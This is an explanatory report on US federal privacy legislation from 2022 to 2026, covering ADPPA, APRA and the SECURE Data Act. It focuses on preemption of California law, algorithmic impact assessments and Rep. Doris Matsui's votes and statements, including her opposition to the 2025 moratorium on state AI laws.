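Some of the industry supported assessments in principle. BSA (2022), the software trade group, agreed in February 2022 that organizations using high-risk AI should have to assess its impact. It was responding to a different bill, Yvette Clarke's Algorithmic Accountability Act. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *220228 Tech Legislation CPC Subcommittee* (2022) opposed Clarke's bill, partly because the Chamber expected companies to be delayed waiting for the FTC to approve low-risk systems. ADPPA did not require that approval.

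### APRA's changes in 2024

The April 2024 draft of APRA kept most of this design. Large data holders would again assess algorithms that posed a consequential risk of harm, according to Inside Privacy's *Certain Provisions in the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024* (2024). According to DLA Piper (2024), these holders would have two years to finish the first assessment, and developers would again have to evaluate algorithms before deploying them.

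The 2024 draft's main addition was a right to opt out of algorithmic decisions. A company that used an algorithm to make or help make a consequential decision, meaning one about housing, jobs, education, healthcare, insurance, credit or access to public accommodations, would have to tell people and let them refuse. MeriTalk's *New Data Privacy Bill Draft Features Algorithm Pushback* (2024) opened with this provision. The Congressional Research Service (2024) also highlighted it, along with a right to sue that would start immediately instead of after a long delay, as in ADPPA.

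The opt-out addressed one of the complaints about ADPPA, but it would not have replaced the assessments. A woman could have asked the job platform to consider her application without the software. She would have had little reason to ask unless she knew that the software favored men, and if she did opt out, the software would have kept scoring everyone else the same way.

A new draft on May 21 changed who would assess the algorithms. Brandon Pugh and Steven Ward, quoted in R Street Institute's *House Energy and Commerce panel advances draft privacy bill*, described a "new focus" on certified independent auditors, who would report to the company. A company could instead assess its own algorithms and send the results to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy. The *American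 Privacy Rights Act cheat sheet* (2024) describes the same choice for large data holders that use AI to make consequential decisions.

This improved on ADPPA, which required no audits, but only for companies that chose one. A company with something to hide could assess itself instead, and its report would go to an agency that doesn't enforce consumer protection law. Under ADPPA and the April draft, the report would have gone to the FTC.

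On May 23 the subcommittee in charge of consumer privacy sent the draft to the full committee. On June 20 the committee's leaders released another version that dropped the ban on discrimination, the assessments, the evaluations and the opt-out, apparently to win over Republicans.

Civil rights groups turned against the bill. The Lawyers' Committee, which had sent Brody to testify in favor of ADPPA's civil rights section two years earlier, urged representatives to vote against it. Dozens of other groups asked the House committee to restore the provisions or postpone the markup.

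The deletions didn't win over the bill's business opponents either. An advertisers' lobby group declared its "strong opposition" to the June draft because it expected the draft to harm the advertising economy, according to Biometric Update's *Opposition to U.S. federal privacy law grows louder* (2024).

The committee planned to mark up the bill on June 27 but canceled the meeting shortly before it was due to start. News reports and Pallone, by then the committee's senior Democrat, blamed opposition from House Republican leaders. Majority Leader Steve Scalise had objected to letting individuals sue, which the June draft still allowed. So the bill had lost its civil rights supporters because of the deletions, yet it kept what the leadership disliked most. The committee never rescheduled the markup, and APRA expired with that Congress in January 2025.

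## Matsui's votes and positions on the federal bills and on overriding California law

Matsui voted in committee to advance ADPPA in July 2022 but warned that she would not support it on the House floor without further changes. California Democrats objected mainly that the bill would override much of their state's privacy law. In 2025, Matsui led California members in opposing a federal ban on state AI laws. She does not appear to have commented publicly on APRA or on the SECURE Data Act, the Republican privacy bill of 2026.

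### The committee vote on ADPPA

The House Energy and Commerce Committee took up ADPPA on July 20, 2022. Its *Full Committee Markup Action Sheet* (2022) shows that members agreed by voice vote to a rewritten text from Pallone and to six amendments. They held recorded votes only on an amendment by Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, and on the bill itself.

Matsui was one of the 53 members who voted yes in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Roll Call Vote #137* (2022). Eshoo and Nanette Barragán cast the two votes against. The other four California Democrats on the committee, including Scott Peters of San Diego, also voted yes.

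Matsui said she was voting for "additional discussion, because we are not there yet," according to Bloomberg Government's *Landmark Tech Privacy Protection Bill Approved by House Panel*. She said of the bill, "Without additional changes, it will not have my support on the floor." Bloomberg Government reported this warning as part of the dispute over California's law but didn't specify which changes she wanted.

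The 53–2 result therefore overstates the bill's support. Hendrix (2022) reported in *American Data Privacy and Protection Act Clears Committee* that other Californians who voted yes were also unsure whether they would back it on the floor. Their votes did not change the committee outcome, but they might have decided a close floor vote.

### What ADPPA would have done to California's law

Section 404 of the bill barred states from adopting or keeping any law "covered by the provisions of this Act", according to the committee report that Congress published in December 2022. The bill exempted many kinds of state law, including those on civil rights, employee and student privacy, medical records, facial recognition and data breach notices.

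The bill also would have preserved a few specific laws, including Illinois's biometric law and the section of the CCPA that lets people sue after certain data breaches. ADPPA covered most of the CCPA's other subjects, so Californians would have had to rely on the federal versions of the CCPA's rights.

In many cases that would have been a fair trade, because the federal versions were similar or better. The more serious loss would have been California's power to add new protections. In 2023 the state passed the Delete Act, which lets Californians ask every registered data broker to delete their data with a single request. ADPPA had its own section on data brokers, so if it had become law in 2022, a court might well have found that it overrode the Delete Act.

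Pallone and McMorris Rodgers offered Californians a concession at the markup. Their new text let the California Privacy Protection Agency enforce ADPPA as it would otherwise enforce the CCPA. The agency existed mainly to enforce the CCPA, which the bill would have overridden. With the change, it could have kept its investigators and brought cases against companies under the federal law.

But the agency would have enforced Congress's rules instead of California's. The concession didn't let the agency write stricter regulations or let California's legislature or voters pass stricter laws. It gave people reason to worry less about losing the agency, but not about losing California's law.

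### Eshoo's amendment and Peters's reply

Eshoo's amendment would have made the bill a minimum standard. State laws that gave people greater protection would have counted as consistent with it and so remained in force. Eshoo cited HIPAA as a precedent.

The committee rejected the amendment by 48 votes to 8. The committee had only 26 Republicans, so at least 22 Democrats must have voted no. Even most of its Democrats were unwilling to give up preemption.

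Eshoo accepted that the bill would help people in many states, but she did not think it would help Californians, according to Bloomberg Government. The Supreme Court had overturned *Roe v. Wade* a month earlier, and she also argued that a loophole would let law enforcement go after the private data of women seeking abortions.

Peters disagreed, according to Eggerton's *California Democrats Differ Over Comprehensive Federal Privacy Legislation*. He would have liked the bill to take even more from California's law, which he credited with inspiring it. But he thought businesses needed a single standard to know their duties, and he warned that the bill would lose its bipartisan support without preemption.

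He also argued that Californians would gain in at least three ways. The bill limited what data companies could collect even if a customer clicked "agree", banned discriminatory uses of data, and banned targeted advertising to anyone under 17. California allowed such advertising to younger teenagers with permission. Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, supported the last point with a statement from Common Sense Media, which judged the bill far more protective of children than California's law.

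Peters had the better argument about the bill as it stood in 2022. Only five states had passed comprehensive privacy laws, so people in the other 45 stood to gain a great deal, and Californians would have gained some protections as well as losing some. Eshoo was more persuasive about later years, because California could respond to a new kind of data collection within months, while Congress had already spent years failing to pass a first comprehensive privacy law.

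As a compromise, Congress could have exempted the CCPA, as the bill did the Illinois biometric law, and still overridden most other state privacy laws. Businesses would have had two sets of rules instead of one, still far fewer than they have now. Republicans might have refused, since California's law was the one many companies most wanted to escape.

### Why the House never voted on ADPPA

Jan Schakowsky, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the consumer protection subcommittee, hoped for a floor vote the week after the markup. "I think we have the votes to pass the bill," she said. She expected to win over most of the Californians eventually, but didn't think the bill needed all of them.

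The bill did need the support of Nancy Pelosi, the San Francisco Democrat who, as Speaker, largely controlled which bills reached the floor. Around the start of September, Pelosi said the bill should not override California's law. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress mulls data privacy bill that would void California’s tougher protections* (2022) called her statement "a potential death knell". Five advocacy groups, including Consumer Watchdog, warned in a letter that the bill would "swiftly cancel years of progress in California".

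Pelosi promised to work with Pallone on California's concerns, but they never reached a deal that brought the bill to a vote. Even if Pelosi had allowed a vote, ADPPA might have failed in the Senate. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for privacy, had opposed the original House bill and had a privacy bill of her own.

Pallone's committee filed its formal report on December 30, 2022, days before that Congress ended, so Matsui never had to decide whether the final bill had changed enough for her to vote for it.

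California's leaders kept pressing Congress after the bill expired. In February 2023, Governor Gavin Newsom, Attorney General Rob Bonta and the state's privacy agency asked Congress to make any federal privacy law a minimum standard that states could exceed, according to Vote Smart's *Governor Newsom, Attorney General Bonta and CPPA File Letter* (2023).

### APRA in 2024

APRA raised the same dispute because it, too, would have overridden state laws "covered by" its provisions. The June 2024 revisions, which also deleted the civil rights and algorithm rules, narrowed the preemption as a concession to Democrats, according to the reference article *American Privacy Rights Act*. The narrowing did not satisfy the California Privacy Protection Agency, which declared its opposition on June 26, a day before the planned markup, in *H.R. 8818, The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024* (2024).

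Matsui does not appear to have commented publicly on APRA, including its preemption clause and the deleted civil rights provisions. The committee canceled the markup, so she never had to vote on the bill in full committee.

### The attempt to bar state AI laws

In May 2025 committee Republicans added a broader restriction on state law to a budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing any law regulating AI or "automated decision systems" for ten years. Unlike ADPPA, it would not have replaced state rules with federal ones.

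At the markup, Matsui called the moratorium a "slap in the face to American consumers", according to *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025). She pointed to California laws against harms that federal law does not clearly address. Pallone's amendment to remove the moratorium failed by 24 votes to 29.

The committee then approved the communications part of the budget bill, including the moratorium, by 29 votes to 24. An unsigned summary of the meeting, *Markup of Budget Reconciliation Text* (2025), records a party-line vote. Since the committee had 24 Democrats, Matsui must have voted no.

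Matsui's own amendment that night would have required Cabinet secretaries to take cybersecurity training before the government could auction more radio spectrum (Casper, 2025, *House Commerce Advances $88 Billion Spectrum Auction Plan, Turning Back Amendments*). It did not address AI, and it also failed by 24 votes to 29.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was the main defender of the moratorium. "No one believes that AI should be unregulated," he said, but he thought Congress should do the regulating. He wanted to avoid conflicting state laws, and he expected the ban to last only until Congress passed a law. But the moratorium gave Congress no deadline before the ten years ran out, and companies that liked having no state rules would have had less reason to support federal ones.

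The moratorium covered new state AI laws, including any that required impact assessments, as well as AI laws that states had already passed. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had proposed a similar pause in 2024, argued that states could still apply their existing civil rights and consumer protection laws to AI. His argument is reasonable for intentional fraud or obvious discrimination, but civil rights laws mostly don't require companies to test their software, so a state that wanted impact assessments would have needed a new law.

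Peters again took a middle position. He thought federal preemption might be appropriate for AI but objected to a ten-year ban. Matsui opposed preemption at the markup, arguing that it would stop states from protecting their consumers.

Before the House passed the budget bill, Republicans exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties from the bill's moratorium on state AI regulation, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. On June 5, Matsui and a group of California members she led wrote to Senate leaders to oppose the moratorium. They argued that the exemption would make things worse by giving states a reason to create crimes where a civil penalty would do (*Matsui Leads CA Colleagues in Opposing AI Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*, Doris Matsui's office, 2025). A state could no longer fine an AI company under an AI law for misleading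 patients, but it could still prosecute the company.

This was the letter's best argument because it applied even to people who wanted fewer AI rules. The members also warned that the term "automated decision systems" could cover almost any computer processing, and that states would be unable to set special safeguards for AI they bought for their own public schools. They defended specific types of state law, including laws requiring employers to make sure that AI-assisted employment decisions comply with civil rights law.

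The letter objected to blocking state laws "particularly without any meaningful federal alternative" and called for bipartisan federal legislation. It did not specify whether a strong federal law should override California's law or leave it in place, and neither did Matsui's 2022 warning.

The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1. The Trump administration then turned to an executive order against state AI laws. Matsui's GUARDRAILS Act would repeal that order. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so supporters of a national AI standard still need Congress to pass one.

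### The SECURE Data Act

The SECURE Data Act would override more state privacy law than ADPPA would have and put less in its place. A group of committee Republicans led by Joyce spent 15 months on the bill. At the June 2026 hearing, Schakowsky complained that Democrats "have really not been included", according to Hendrix's transcript.

| | ADPPA (2022) | SECURE Data Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| State laws it would override | Those "covered by" the bill, with many exceptions | Those that relate to the bill's provisions |
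| Algorithm assessments | Yearly for large data holders, and before launch for companies of any size | None |
| Enforcement by California's privacy agency | Yes | No |
| Lawsuits by individuals | Yes, after a delay | No |

The choice between "covered by" and "relates to" could decide many cases. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports the bill, explains why in Crenshaw (2026), *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act*. The Supreme Court has read "covering" narrowly, so that a federal rule displaces a state one only if it substantially deals with the same subject. Under "covered by", Congress would therefore have to match each state requirement to be sure of overriding it. "Relates to" could override even a state requirement that has no federal counterpart.

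For example, California requires a business to assess the risks before it uses personal data in ways that significantly threaten privacy, and to review this impact assessment at least every three years. The SECURE Data Act requires no such assessment. If it used ADPPA's wording, California could argue that its requirement survived because Congress had not covered the subject. Under the bill's actual wording, that argument would probably fail. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *H.R. 8413, The SECURE Data Act* (2026) warned that the bill would prevent states from requiring assessments at all.

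A job-matching platform whose software favored men could therefore avoid studying the problem for any regulator. The bill would let people opt out of automated profiling in decisions about employment, lending and housing, but this opt-out has the same weakness as APRA's. According to Crenshaw, the bill also prohibits using personal data to "illegally discriminate" against protected groups. If that covers only discrimination already illegal under other laws, it would not fill the gaps that ADPPA's ban was meant to fill.

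Supporters argued for a single national law. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the committee, compared the bill to his state's privacy law, which a Republican legislature passed and a Democratic governor signed. People in states without a privacy law would gain rights to see, correct and delete their data. The bill would also require companies to get consent before processing the data of children under 16, and would create a national registry of data brokers.

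Crenshaw added that California's recent rules on risk assessments, cybersecurity audits and automated decisions would cost businesses an estimated $4.8 billion over ten years, and each small business an estimated $16,377 a year. These costs are a good reason to exempt small companies or simplify the paperwork, but a weaker reason to stop every state from requiring assessments of even the largest companies.

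Crenshaw also claimed that the bill "mirrors, not diminishes" the protections in state laws. This is wrong about assessments, which the bill omits. According to California's agency, most other states with privacy laws require something similar to California's assessments.

The agency had other objections. Companies could charge for or ignore a person's privacy requests after the first two each year, which could hurt a domestic violence victim who needs to remove her address repeatedly. Companies would also get 45 days to fix any violation before facing enforcement, so they would have less reason to comply before getting caught. The agency would also lose the enforcement role ADPPA had offered it. More than 280,000 Californians had already used its data broker deletion platform by late April.

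Pallone told the hearing that the bill's limits on data collection would do little, because companies could collect what they liked if they disclosed it "in the fine print". He also warned that its preemption clause would invalidate state laws on wiretapping, robocalls, civil rights and children's online safety. ADPPA had expressly preserved civil rights and wiretapping laws. Pallone still supports a national privacy law and called for a compromise like the earlier bills.

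A coalition of Democratic state attorneys general, led by Bonta, also urged Congress to reject the bill. They argued that it would leave privacy law "frozen in time" until Congress acted again, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Among a Dozen States Opposing Federal Privacy Bill* (2026). Eshoo raised the same concern in 2022, and it applies more strongly to the SECURE Data Act because that bill starts from weaker protections.

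Matsui does not sit on the subcommittee that held the hearing, and she does not appear to have commented publicly on the SECURE Data Act. Her opposition to the AI moratorium doesn't establish her position on the bill, because the moratorium offered no federal protections in place of the state ones. The bill had not become law by December 2026 and will expire with this Congress in early January 2027 unless it passes first.
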